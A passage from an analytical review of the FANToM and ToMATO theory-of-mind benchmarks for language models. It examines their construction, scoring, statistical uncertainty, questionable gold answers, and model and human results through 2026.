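Part of this gap arises because a list is correct only if the model is right about every character. GPT-4 scored about 86% on yes-or-no questions about answerability and 90% on those about information access. These are F1 scores, but they are close enough to accuracy for a rough estimate. If GPT-4 judged four characters independently at those rates, it would get about 55% of the answerability lists right (0.86⁴) and 66% of the information-access lists (0.90⁴). It actually scored 38% and 36%, so the change of format did lower its scores, but by less than a direct comparison with the yes-or-no results implies.

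The strict score is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. If GPT-4's errors on the two lists and the choice question were independent, it would get all three right in 0.733 × 0.378 × 0.364 ≈ 10% of sets. It scored 12.3%, even though the strict score also requires correct answers to the yes-or-no questions. So its errors were somewhat concentrated in the same sets, and the low strict score mostly reflects low scores on the lists.

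Kim and colleagues also checked more directly whether the model's answerability and information-access answers for each character agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. GPT-4's answers agreed 66.8% of the time, so for about a third of the characters it contradicted itself about what they knew. Step-by-step reasoning raised agreement to 73.4%.

When models reasoned step by step, they more often correctly left uninformed characters off the lists, but most also left off more characters who did know the fact. They may have become less likely to list anyone, rather than better at identifying who knew the fact.

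FANToM also has control sets in which no character missed the fact, which serve the same purpose as true-belief stories. In 2024, Kim and colleagues posted results for the main and control sets in the benchmark's online repository. One version of GPT-3.5 got 10.1% of the multiple-choice belief questions right when the character had missed the fact and 96.0% when the character had heard it. The model apparently chose the option containing the fact nearly every time, whether or not the character knew it. GPT-4 Turbo's strict score was 1.6% on the main sets and 18.4% on the controls.

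### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Lukas Frei reran part of FANToM on newer models and posted the results on LessWrong, an online forum. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Frei compares these scores with 12.3% for GPT-4 and 87.5% for humans.

The improvement since 2023 is too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain. GPT-4 scored 12.3% when it answered immediately and 26.6% when it reasoned step by step. The second score is probably a fairer starting point, since newer models usually reason before they answer. Some of the gain may also come from more lenient or more accurate grading. Kim and colleagues used programs that look for certain words and compare meanings, which can mark a correct but oddly worded answer as wrong. Frei replaced these programs with a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano.

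To save money and time, Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the same mix of types and lengths. The 67.4% score must be based on fewer than 174 sets, because 117 correct out of 174 would be 67.2% and 118 would be 67.8%. It may leave out the control sets, as the 2023 scores do. All four models that Frei tested now have successors, which may have closed more of the gap.

The human figure is shakier than any of these. Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets between them, with one person per set, and got 28 fully right. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

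(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of sets and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.875 and n = 32, it runs from about 72% to 95%. For GPT-5.5, it runs from about 60% to 75%, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

People scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 31 points for the difference. People probably did outscore the model, but their lead could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The true uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats the sets as independent, although each volunteer answered about three of them and many sets share a conversation.

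The human score is also based on fewer questions per set. The volunteers answered only the multiple-choice belief question and the two list questions, because Kim and colleagues thought adding the yes-or-no questions would be redundant. The models had to answer all of them, so they had more chances to make a mistake.

However, the volunteers' eight errors fell in only four sets. They missed two choice questions, three answerability lists and three information-access lists. People seem to have either followed a conversation or lost track of it, and the strict score is meant to detect that consistency. Some of those four sets could also have had bad gold answers.

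Frei found at least one FANToM question with a questionable gold answer. In the conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina joins and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the gold answer, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model gave an answer that is at least as good, which was that Collin thinks she does know, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena.

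The fault probably comes from the generator's prompt, which says that anyone who joins "comes back after leaving the conversation". But a conversation that starts with three people and grows to five must include newcomers, who would then claim to be returning to a conversation they had never been in. Other sets could have the same problem.

Some errors were clearly the models' own. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as having heard the story because Josue had told it to the group. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation. It was reluctant to accept that a listener knew something said in front of them unless the listener explicitly showed it. Frei found that such caution often led models to leave people off lists of who knew something. In 2023, the more common error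 was to include people who did not know.

### Why FANToM scores differ so much

Few researchers have published strict scores for recent models. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested models on 64 of the short conversations. GPT-4o scored 11.1% answering directly and 40.7% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models did no better overall: o1-preview scored 44.4%, DeepSeek R1 37.9%, and o3-mini no more than 1.9% at any effort setting. De Haan and colleagues reprinted this study's ToMi scores because running the benchmarks on newer models would have cost too much.

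The 2025 paper also introduces thought-tracing, a method where a model keeps several guesses about what a character is thinking. After each thing the character says or does, the model gives more weight to the guesses that explain it best. GPT-4o scored 54.7% using thought-tracing together with step-by-step reasoning.

Other researchers count each question separately, which gives much higher numbers. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues tested models on 1,805 FANToM questions. GPT-3.5 got 77.6% right, more than GPT-5.6 Luna (72.2%) or DeepSeek-V4-Flash (61.8%). The same version of GPT-3.5 had a strict score of 0.2% in the 2024 results. The two sets of questions differ, but most of this gap must come from the scoring. Counting questions separately also gives more credit for shortcuts like those in Zhong and colleagues' audit. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026)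 nevertheless lists this kind of accuracy as the measure for FANToM.

Wang and Zang, in *ABACUS* (November 2026), devised a third measure. In each of 100 conversations, they found a character who knew one fact and had missed another. The model answered three questions about each fact: whether the character knew it, whether the character could answer a question about it, and what the character believed. Pairing the facts penalises a model that always assumes the character knows a fact or always assumes the character doesn't.

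Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, got all six answers right for 35% of the characters at its highest reasoning setting. Its accuracy on single questions ranged from 73% to 84.5% and was highest on beliefs. It is hard to tell how many of its errors were due to debatable gold answers, and the 35% is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 67.4%, but the result makes it less likely that FANToM has become easy for every strong model.

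Wang and Zang also had Kimi K3 write fixed procedures for a much smaller model, Kev-4B. Each procedure breaks a question into simpler ones, Kev-4B answers them, and a program combines the answers. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy on belief questions from 61.0% to 89.5%, above Kimi K3's own 84.5%. As with RecToM on Hi-ToM, a model does much better when something else supplies the procedure. The result also means FANToM's belief questions are regular enough for one procedure to fit nearly all of them.

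### Kailey never finds out

FANToM's questions cover only what its characters know and believe. The characters also reveal what they want, intend and feel as they talk about their pets, travels and retirement plans, but no question covers this. They are also strangers making small talk. Kim et al. note that reasoning about friends, relatives or colleagues could be quite different, since people who know each other can draw on what they have shared before.

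FANToM's construction also prevents characters from learning what they missed. The prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier details when someone returns, and GPT-4 then selects only facts that did not come up again. If Linda said, "My golden retriever loves the beach," after Kailey came back, the dog's breed could no longer be used as a fact Kailey had missed. People usually catch up through such mentions in real conversations. FANToM's questions are therefore all static, with none about how a returning character's belief changed, what changed it, or whether the others noticed.

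Finally, the model reads the conversation but takes no part in it. Someone in the room could have asked Kailey whether she had heard about the dog, but the model is given a complete transcript and never has to find out what someone knows. *AURA* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that looks for missing information before answering. On 80 of FANToM's yes-or-no answerability questions, GPT-4o-mini got 72.5% right when it answered directly and 52.5% with this method. According to the paper, this was because the model already had the whole conversation, so there was little left to look for.

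## How ToMATO is built and checked

In January 2025, Kazutoshi Shinoda and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT released *ToMATO*, a benchmark of two-person conversations in which characters misunderstand each other because they can't read each other's thoughts. In FANToM, characters miss things because they leave the room. Language models play ToMATO's characters, and each writes a private thought before every line of dialogue. These thoughts become the correct answers to questions about what the characters believe, intend, want, feel and know.

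### Three gaps in earlier benchmarks

Most earlier benchmarks covered few kinds of mental state, and their second-order questions were only about beliefs. ToMATO has first- and second-order questions about all five kinds. For example, one question may be about what Bob wants and another about what Alice thinks Bob wants. Shinoda and colleagues left out the other two ATOMS categories, percepts and non-literal communication, because these may require pictures or sound and are hard to put into words.

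In earlier benchmarks, characters were wrong only about facts, such as where an object was, or about what somebody else believed. ToMATO's characters can also be wrong about each other's feelings, desires, intentions and knowledge. For example, Bob may think that Alice feels relieved when she is actually frustrated. ToMATO uses "false belief" only for mistakes about another character's mind, so Sally's belief about her marble would not count. Its comparison of benchmarks is a little unfair to Hi-ToM, which it lists as having no false beliefs, although Hi-ToM characters who leave before the object moves often have one.

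Characters' personalities rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, except in OpenToM, where the character who moves an object has one of three personality types. ToMATO's characters have 15 combinations of traits, so researchers can check whether a model is more accurate about some kinds of people than others.

### Scenarios, goals and personalities

To make ToMATO, Shinoda and colleagues had two copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct talk to each other and report what they were thinking, partly because the model's weights are public and fixed. They decided against using human conversations and self-reports because of the cost, the risk to privacy, and evidence that people often describe their own minds inaccurately.

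ToMATO takes its scenarios and characters from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced 90 social scenarios and 40 characters to test how well language models pursue social goals. Each scenario has a situation that both characters know about and a private goal for each of them. In one, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80, the seller wants to get $90, and neither knows the other's goal.

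In ToMATO, each model gets a system prompt, a set of instructions given before the conversation. The prompt contains both characters' names, ages and occupations, the scenario, and the model's own goal and personality. The personality consists of one adjective for each of the "big five" traits that psychologists commonly use: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For instance, a model might have to play an open, conscientious, introverted, agreeable and stable person.

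Five traits with two settings each would allow 32 combinations, but only 15 occur. In all five combinations where the character is neurotic, the character is also unconscientious. So if a model does badly on neurotic characters, it is hard to tell which of the two traits is responsible.

The number of scenarios is also unclear. According to the *ToMATO* paper, the researchers took 160 scenarios, 20 from each of SOTOPIA's eight sources, and gave each one to five pairs of characters, which makes 800 conversations. The published code instead takes 160 combinations of a scenario and a pair, and runs each combination five times, once for each kind of mental state, which also makes 800. The code's version is more plausible because SOTOPIA's paper describes only 90 scenarios, and because running five pairs through 160 scenarios for each of five mental states would have made 4,000 conversations.

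The difference matters because the five pairs were supposed to show how personality affects the results in the same scenario. If the code is right, characters with different personalities often appear in different scenarios, and some scenarios may be harder than others.

### Inner speech

Telling a model to think about its character's feelings does not guarantee that it will write about feelings. Shinoda and colleagues therefore start each reply for the model, with an opening bracket and a few words that the model has to continue. They call this inner-speech prompting. These are the opening words, with "he" changing to "she" or "they" where necessary:

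| Mental state | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | (I think | (I think that he thinks |
| Intention | (I will | (I think that he will |
| Desire | (I want | (I think that he wants |
| Emotion | (I feel | (I think that he feels |
| Knowledge | (I know | (I think that he knows |

The model completes the thought, closes the bracket and then writes the character's words in quotation marks. A program deletes everything in brackets before the other model receives this line.

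Each conversation covers one kind of mental state, and the two characters have fixed roles. The one who speaks first, A, always writes first-order thoughts ("I feel ..."). The other, B, always writes second-order thoughts about A ("I think that he feels ..."). Their turns follow two formulas:

uᵢᴬ, mᵢᴬ ~ π_A(u, m | p_SYᴬ, C₁:ᵢ₋₁, p_IS¹)

uᵢᴮ, mᵢᴮ ~ π_B(u, m | p_SYᴮ, C₁:ᵢ₋₁, uᵢᴬ, p_IS²)

The symbols have these meanings:

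- π_A and π_B are the copies of Llama that play A and B.
- uᵢ is what a character says on turn i, and mᵢ is the thought that goes with it.
- p_SY is the character's system prompt.
- C₁:ᵢ₋₁ is everything that both characters said before turn i.
- p_IS¹ and p_IS² are the opening words for first-order and second-order thoughts.
- The sign ~ means that the model draws its output at random, with likelier outputs coming up more often.

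In the formulas, A's thought and line depend on A's instructions, the conversation so far and the opening words. B's depend on the same things for B, plus what A has just said. Neither formula includes the other character's thoughts, goal or personality. This creates the information asymmetry in ToMATO without requiring a character to leave the room. The formulas also omit each model's own earlier thoughts, which the published code does provide to that model.

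Each character speaks seven times, because longer conversations became repetitive. With two fixed greetings at the start, this makes 16 lines.

Hiding personalities is more realistic for some pairs than for others. In SOTOPIA, friends, relatives and partners can see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, but in ToMATO, old friends start out knowing as little about each other's personalities as strangers do.

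Some of the opening words also fit the mental states they are meant to express only loosely. "I think that he will" can introduce any prediction, and a person can expect a friend to lose his temper without thinking that he intends to. "I know" can introduce a guess, because the model isn't required to finish the sentence with something true.

An advantage of the method is that the model writes the thought first and is told to base its line on it, so the thought helps produce the line rather than explaining it afterwards. *Infusing Theory of Mind* (2025) found that just having models write down mental states between turns brought them closer to their goals in conversations. DToM-Track, a later benchmark about changing beliefs, also uses inner speech to create its conversations.

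### From a thought to a question

One of ToMATO's published examples is a conversation about emotions between two friends, Liam and Ethan. Liam has noticed that Ethan seems distant. Ethan first says that he is just busy, and then admits that his restaurant is doing badly and that he is behind on his bills. The next exchange becomes a question as follows:

1. The program starts Liam's reply with "(I feel". The first model completes the thought. It then has Liam say that Ethan won't sort this out on his own, and offer to look at his finances.
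2. The program deletes Liam's thought and passes on what he said.
3. The program starts Ethan's reply with "(I think that he feels". The second model completes this with "a mix of concern and annoyance" and some further detail. It then has Ethan say that he doesn't want to be a burden, before he accepts the offer.
4. Another program puts Ethan's thought into the third person. This is the gold answer.
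5. The program picks three of Ethan's six other thoughts at random, to serve as distractors.
6. It fills in a question template with the names and Ethan's line: how does Ethan think that Liam feels when Ethan says this?

These are the four options, condensed:

| Ethan thinks that Liam feels ... | |
|---|---|
| Concerned and eager to help, but a bit worried about getting involved | Distractor |
| Determined and serious, as if he is taking charge | Distractor |
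| Concerned and annoyed, as if he saw this coming and Ethan should have asked sooner | Gold answer |
| Warm and friendly, and happy to help | Distractor |

The gold answer is plausible, since Liam has just been rather blunt. But Liam has also said that Ethan needs a plan and offered to go through Ethan's finances with him, so "taking charge" fits at least as well. That option counts as wrong only because the model playing Ethan wrote it on a different turn.

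The gold answer in ToMATO is a thought that a model wrote before a line of dialogue, whereas in a ToMi story it follows from who was in the room. On another run, the model might have written a different thought and then much the same line. Readers see only the conversation, so they can at best pick the most likely thought.

Shinoda and colleagues took the distractors from the same character's other thoughts because wrong answers that people write on purpose are often easy to spot, for instance by their shorter length. Ethan's other thoughts have the same style as the gold answer and concern the same two people. However, he also really had those thoughts at some point. If he believes throughout the conversation that Liam is worried about him, several options may be correct.

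### Choosing the false-belief questions

A and B both write about A's state of mind, so comparing their thoughts can show whether B has understood A. For example, if Liam had written that he felt relieved that Ethan had opened up, Ethan would have been wrong to think Liam was annoyed.

Three human annotators and GPT-4o mini compared the two thoughts for each turn. A question went into the false-belief subset, ToMATO-FB, if GPT-4o mini and most of the annotators agreed that B had at least partly misunderstood A. The subset has 806 questions, all second-order.

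| | First-order questions | Second-order questions | False-belief questions | Share of second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 551 | 558 | 237 | 42% |
| Intention | 595 | 515 | 122 | 24% |
| Desire | 453 | 572 | 158 | 28% |
| Emotion | 495 | 501 | 127 | 25% |
| Knowledge | 582 | 579 | 162 | 28% |
| Total | 2,676 | 2,725 | 806 | 30% |

The word "partly" makes this a loose standard, because two sentences about someone's feelings nearly always differ in some respect, whereas Sally's marble is either in the basket or in the box. If Liam feels concerned and tired, and Ethan thinks Liam feels concerned and annoyed, one judge may call this a misunderstanding and another may not.

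The published figures suggest that the judges often disagreed. The annotators found a misunderstanding in 49.8% of the second-order questions they judged, and GPT-4o mini found one in 46.6% of another sample. If they had judged independently at those rates, they would both have found one about 23% of the time. They both found one in 30% of the final second-order questions, which isn't much more. This comparison is rough because the three percentages come from different sets of questions.

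The wrong options in the false-belief questions also differ from those in classic ones. In the Sally-Anne story, the wrong option is the marble's real location, so a child who ignores Sally's point of view will choose it. In ToMATO, the wrong options are other thoughts Ethan has, and Liam's real feelings are usually not among the options. A model that confuses how Liam feels with how Ethan thinks he feels may still choose correctly, if the right answer is the option closest to Liam's real feelings.

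### Which hidden information matters

To test whether the hidden information causes misunderstandings, Shinoda and colleagues generated more conversations in which the characters could see each other's system prompts, thoughts or both. The system prompts contain the characters' goals and personalities. For each version, GPT-4o mini judged 3,000 cases, and three people judged 200 by majority vote. The table shows how often B misunderstood A.

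| Hidden from the other character | According to people | According to GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, personalities and thoughts | 51.0% | 46.6% |
| Thoughts only | 32.0% | 40.4% |
| Goals and personalities only | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| Nothing | 30.5% | 39.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that hiding both encourages false beliefs. Human judgments support this, since the rate of false beliefs was about 20 points higher when both were hidden than when neither was. With 200 cases per version, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But hiding only one made almost no difference, which is surprising if each contributes to misunderstandings.

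In GPT-4o mini's judgments, however, hiding goals and personalities raised the rate of misunderstandings between characters by six or seven points. Hiding thoughts, the method's most distinctive feature, raised it by at most 1.4 points, which could easily be noise.

In the last row, where nothing was hidden, B's model could read A's thought before writing its own, yet people found that B had misunderstood A in 30.5% of cases. Some of these may be differences in wording that the judges counted as mistakes. The instructions also require a different thought on every turn, so B may have had to write something new even when A's feelings had not changed. Whatever the cause, some of the questions in ToMATO-FB probably arose the same way and don't reflect anything hidden from B.

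### From 11,200 questions to 5,400

The 800 conversations produced 11,200 questions, one for each line other than the greetings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the questions in two stages, with three people for each judgment.

Three people first read the conversations, and at least two of them judged 95.4% to be consistent and 98.8% to be harmless. The researchers removed the 5.8% that failed either check, which left 753 conversations.

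Then the workers checked whether the gold answer was the only correct option. For 91.7% of the questions, a majority agreed that it was. GPT-4o mini did the same check, and a question stayed in only if it passed both checks.

About 5,400 questions remained. If these were the only filters, GPT-4o mini must have rejected between 44% and 47% of the questions that the workers had accepted. The model's filtering therefore shaped the benchmark much more than the workers' did. It may have removed ambiguous questions that the workers missed, or good questions that it misclassified.

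GPT-4o mini is also one of the nine models that Shinoda and colleagues tested, which complicates the results. It had an advantage over the others because the questions whose gold answers it rejected had been removed. It still got about a quarter of the remaining questions wrong, so it evidently failed to choose many answers that it had accepted as correct when checking them.

The finished conversations are somewhat longer than FANToM's short ones, and their lines average 42 tokens, compared with 31. The researchers ask others to use ToMATO only for testing, so that models do not learn the answers in training.

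### Words that give the answer away

Shinoda and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, using a test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should reveal the answer in a good test of language understanding. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, for example, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negative review, and does not judge the review by that word alone. To see whether a word is a cue, they calculate

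z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of options that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those options that are correct, and p₀ is the chance level, which is 25% in ToMATO. Suppose that "worried" appears in 100 options and 35 of them are correct. Then z is 0.10 / 0.043, or about 2.3. If it appeared in only 20 options and seven were correct, the share would be the same but z would be about 1.0, because a few lucky cases could easily produce it.

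In *ToMATO*, a word counts as biased if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. These are the shares of biased words in the options of four benchmarks, including Social-IQa, which has questions about everyday social situations:

| Benchmark | Biased words |
|---|---|
| ToMATO | 1.16% |
| Social-IQa | 3.34% |
| FANToM | 4.49% |
| ToMBench | 6.04% |

ToMATO's low figure follows almost automatically from the way it chooses distractors. Each of a character's seven thoughts is the correct answer to one question and a possible distractor in the other six. Each question uses three of the six available thoughts as distractors, so a thought is a distractor in three questions on average. Before any filtering, each thought is therefore correct in about a quarter of the questions in which it appears. The same is true of every word in the thought, whether the word is "worried" or "restaurant".

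The differences between the other benchmarks are harder to interpret. Even without real bias, about 5% of common words would pass the 1.96 threshold by chance, while very rare words seldom would. The percentages therefore depend partly on how many questions a benchmark has and how varied its vocabulary is. To limit such chance results when testing 28,000 words at once, Gardner and colleagues required a much higher z, about 5, to count a word as biased.

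This test uses only the options, so it cannot find cues that connect an option to the question. To check for such cues, Shinoda and colleagues used a lexical-overlap baseline, which always chooses the option that shares the most words with the question. It scored 36.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did worst on second-order questions about emotions (28.5%) and best on false-belief questions about knowledge (46.3%).

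Some overlap is inevitable in this design, because the question quotes a line that the model wrote from the gold answer. A character who thinks "I know the rent is due on Friday" may well mention the rent next. A model being tested can then match the thought to the line by topic, without considering what the character is probably thinking. The program's score shows that counting shared words is not enough to do well, but a language model can also recognise a shared topic when the words differ.

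### Whether the personalities show

Dividing the questions by personality is useful only if the model follows instructions such as to be neurotic. To check that it does, the researchers generated new conversations in one scenario from each of SOTOPIA's eight sources, using all 32 combinations of traits, and calculated z-scores for the words in the characters' thoughts. The word "worried" was unusually common in the thoughts of neurotic characters, as was "happy" in those of stable ones.

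They also made pairs of conversations in which a character differed in only one trait, such as agreeableness. GPT-4o mini and human judges had to decide in which conversation the character showed more of that trait, or answer that there was no difference. The table shows how often they chose the intended conversation.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini (80 pairs) | People (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 75.0% | 86.7% |
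| Conscientiousness | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Extraversion | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Agreeableness | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Neuroticism | 82.5% | 73.3% |

Four of the traits are fairly visible, though the human figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs. Conscientiousness is doubtful, since people identified it in nine of 15 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 80%. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that this trait comes through less well than the others. It may be hard to see in a short conversation because people show it mainly by what they do afterwards.

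## What ToMATO found and what it leaves out

*ToMATO* reports scores for nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models were available even then. For example, the nine include GPT-4o mini but not the larger GPT-4o. Random guessing would score 25%.

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| People | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 77.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.5% |
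| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 47.5% |
| Lexical-overlap program | 36.8% |

The human figure is not quite comparable with the models' overall scores because it includes a separate set of answers to false-belief questions, which are the hardest. The models' scores average only the first- and second-order results. On that basis, people scored 90.3% (289 of 320), which puts them about 12 points ahead of Llama-3.1 70B rather than nine.

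The next table breaks down the scores of people and GPT-4o mini.

| | People, first-order | People, second-order | People, false belief | GPT-4o mini, first-order | GPT-4o mini, second-order | GPT-4o mini, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| Intention | 96.9% | 93.8% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 64.9% | 47.4% |
| Desire | 93.8% | 84.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 75.7% | 71.8% |
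| Emotion | 93.8% | 81.2% | 71.9% | 77.2% | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| Knowledge | 96.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 58.6% |
| Average | 93.8% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 69.5% | 62.0% |

When the same team later retested models, every model scored lower on questions about false beliefs. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) compared these with second-order questions in which one character is right about the other. Five models scored 10 to 15 points lower on the false-belief questions (62.0% against 72.5% for GPT-4o mini). In the original ToMATO results, Llama-3 8B did worse than the lexical-overlap program on false beliefs about everything except emotions.

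One explanation is that models confuse what Liam feels with what Ethan thinks he feels, which doesn't lead to a wrong answer when Ethan is right. Another is that the conversation gives less support for the gold answer in these questions, because a character who misreads somebody may have a thought that a careful reader wouldn't expect. That would make the questions harder for people too. Their score did fall, from 86.9% to 81.3%, but with 160 answers in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance.

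On first-order questions, most models did best on desires and worst on knowledge. The researchers point out that children also understand desires before beliefs. People got 89 of 96 knowledge questions right on ToMATO, more than for any other mental state, so bad gold answers are unlikely to explain why models did poorly on them.

The ToMATO paper also concludes that models are not robust to differences in characters' personalities. GPT-4o mini scored 75.5% on first-order questions about neurotic characters and 78.1% on those about stable ones. On second-order questions, the scores were 63.0% and 71.0%. The first-order gap could be noise, but the second-order gap is probably real. Its cause is unclear, since ToMATO's neurotic characters are also all unconscientious and may appear in different scenarios. The lexical-overlap program also did worse on second-order questions about neurotic characters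 (32.7% against 37.0%), so these questions may contain fewer surface clues. People may also find neurotic characters harder to read, but there are no human scores for each personality to check this.

### Which gaps survive

The human baseline comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. They answered 32 questions for each of the 15 human scores in the table, or 480 in all.

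On false beliefs about emotions, people scored 71.9% and GPT-4o mini scored 72.0%, but the samples are too small to show that they perform equally well. People answered 23 of 32 questions correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 55% to 84%. GPT-4o mini answered 127 such questions, and its interval is about 64% to 79%. Combined, these intervals mean people could be anywhere from 19 points behind the model to 15 points ahead.

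The same calculation for the other pairs of scores shows that people were ahead by more than chance would explain in nine of the 15. These are all three comparisons for intention, all three for knowledge, the second-order and false-belief comparisons for belief, and the first-order comparison for emotion. First-order emotion and second-order knowledge only just qualify, and none of the comparisons for desire do.

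The combined scores are more certain. People's score of 90.3% has an interval of about 87% to 93%, well above any model's score. On false beliefs, the interval for people is about 74% to 87%, while Llama-3.1 70B, the best model, averaged 65.0%. As with FANToM, the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because some questions share a conversation.

It is also unclear whether these scores come from individuals. According to the paper's appendix, annotation decisions were made by majority vote unless otherwise stated. If this rule covers the baseline, the scores come from small panels, and one person working alone would probably do worse.

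### Later runs and training

Chung and colleagues included 1,396 of ToMATO's questions in their October 2026 comparison. Three of their models also appear in the original paper.

| Model | Original paper | October 2026, on a subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.2% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 81.9% |
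| Jev-1.13 | | 83.6% |

GPT-3.5 gained 26 points on the subset, for no obvious reason. The subset can't be that much easier, because GPT-4o mini gained less than two points. GPT-3.5 also can't have learned the answers in training, because this version is older than ToMATO.

Differences between papers may reflect how researchers prompted the models for answers as much as what the models could work out. When Shinoda and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of the prompt, Llama-3 8B scored 25.6% on first-order questions, which is no better than guessing. When they made the model's reply begin with the same words, it scored 64.0%. In another test, a different opening gave it a score of 16.2%, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini fell from 77.7% to 50.5% with the step-by-step prompt.

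The method tested starts the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes", using the name of the character in the question. It raised Llama-3 8B's first-order score from 54.9% to 67.5%. Llama-3 70B gained less, rising from 81.4% to 83.1% on first-order questions and from 62.7% to 67.0% on false beliefs.

Other researchers have used ToMATO to compare models with and without reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) ran nine models on it, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. These runs don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better than Luna.

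Training can raise even a small model's score on ToMATO to about the human level. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 2,500 questions they had generated in ToMATO's style. With reinforcement learning and written reasoning, its score on the original benchmark rose from 67.5% to 90.0%, close to the human score of 90.3%.

Some of this improvement is probably specific to ToMATO. *ToMATO* describes a similar experiment in which the researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 7,000 new questions. The model's score rose from 44.8% to 67.9% on scenarios from sources that were not in the training data. But on Social-IQa, the benchmark about everyday social situations, its score fell from 63.9% to 46.7%. The model may have learned how these characters phrase their thoughts and lost some of its broader social understanding.

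The Qwen model learned something from its written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answer from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model, which then scored 82.0%. However, reasoning of this kind can make the answer obvious before the model states it.

In another experiment, training the model only on first-order questions raised its score on second-order questions from 62.2% to 84.8%. The model may have learned a general skill. But it may also be that many second-order questions don't need second-order reasoning, since a model can ignore the words "does Ethan think" and still answer correctly whenever Ethan is right about Liam.

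### Whether the conversation determines the answer

Because ToMATO's characters are invented, nobody can prove its gold answers about their thoughts wrong. The question is whether a reader can infer those thoughts from the conversation alone.

People chose the gold answer for 94% of first-order questions, 87% of second-order ones and 81% of those about false beliefs. Their misses must come from a mix of careless answers and questions that the conversation doesn't settle. These scores cover only the questions kept after the filtering.

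Jev, the model that gives a probability for each option, assigned at least 90% to its chosen answer on 651 of the 1,396 questions, and 98% of those choices matched the gold answer. Of its choices on the other 745, about 71% matched. Nearly half of the questions thus seem to have a clear answer, while the others are harder or more ambiguous.

Llama-3 70B played both characters and wrote their thoughts. When it took the test without the private information it had while writing, it chose the thought it had written only 76.0% of the time.

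Llama-3 70B may have had an advantage over other companies' models because it was reading text in its own style. The researchers acknowledge that comparing Llama models with others on ToMATO is unfair. The two large Llama models came first and second, but Google's much smaller Gemma-2 9B was less than one point behind Llama-3 70B. The two small Llama models did worse than Mistral 7B, so any advantage they had was too small to put them ahead of it.

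It is hard to say how much this advantage affected the scores, or how much GPT-4o mini benefited from helping to filter the questions. Only 4.4 points separate the top four models, so their order means little. The 12-point gap between fourth and fifth place is more likely to reflect a real difference.

### One moment at a time

Because ToMATO's distractors come from other turns, the model has to work out which of Ethan's thoughts goes with the quoted line, and a general idea of how he sees Liam is not enough.

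According to the ToMATO paper, the benchmark "can also evaluate the understanding of dynamic changes in mental states", because characters can report their thoughts at any point. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, disagree, saying that ToMATO does not capture questions about what someone believed before a change, what they believe after it, or when it happened. Their own benchmark, DToM-Track, uses conversations in which beliefs change at planned points.

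Both claims are partly true. Suppose Mara thinks a concert starts at eight, then learns on her fourth turn that it starts at seven. ToMATO could quote something she says on her second turn and include both times among the answer options. A model that has read the whole conversation would have to set aside what she learns later, so the question would in effect be about a prior belief.

But ToMATO contains such questions only by accident. No one marked the turns where a character changed her mind, so these questions can't be scored separately. Different thoughts are also poor evidence of a change, because the model was instructed to write a new one on each turn. Mara may think about the starting time on one turn and about parking on the next without changing her mind about either.

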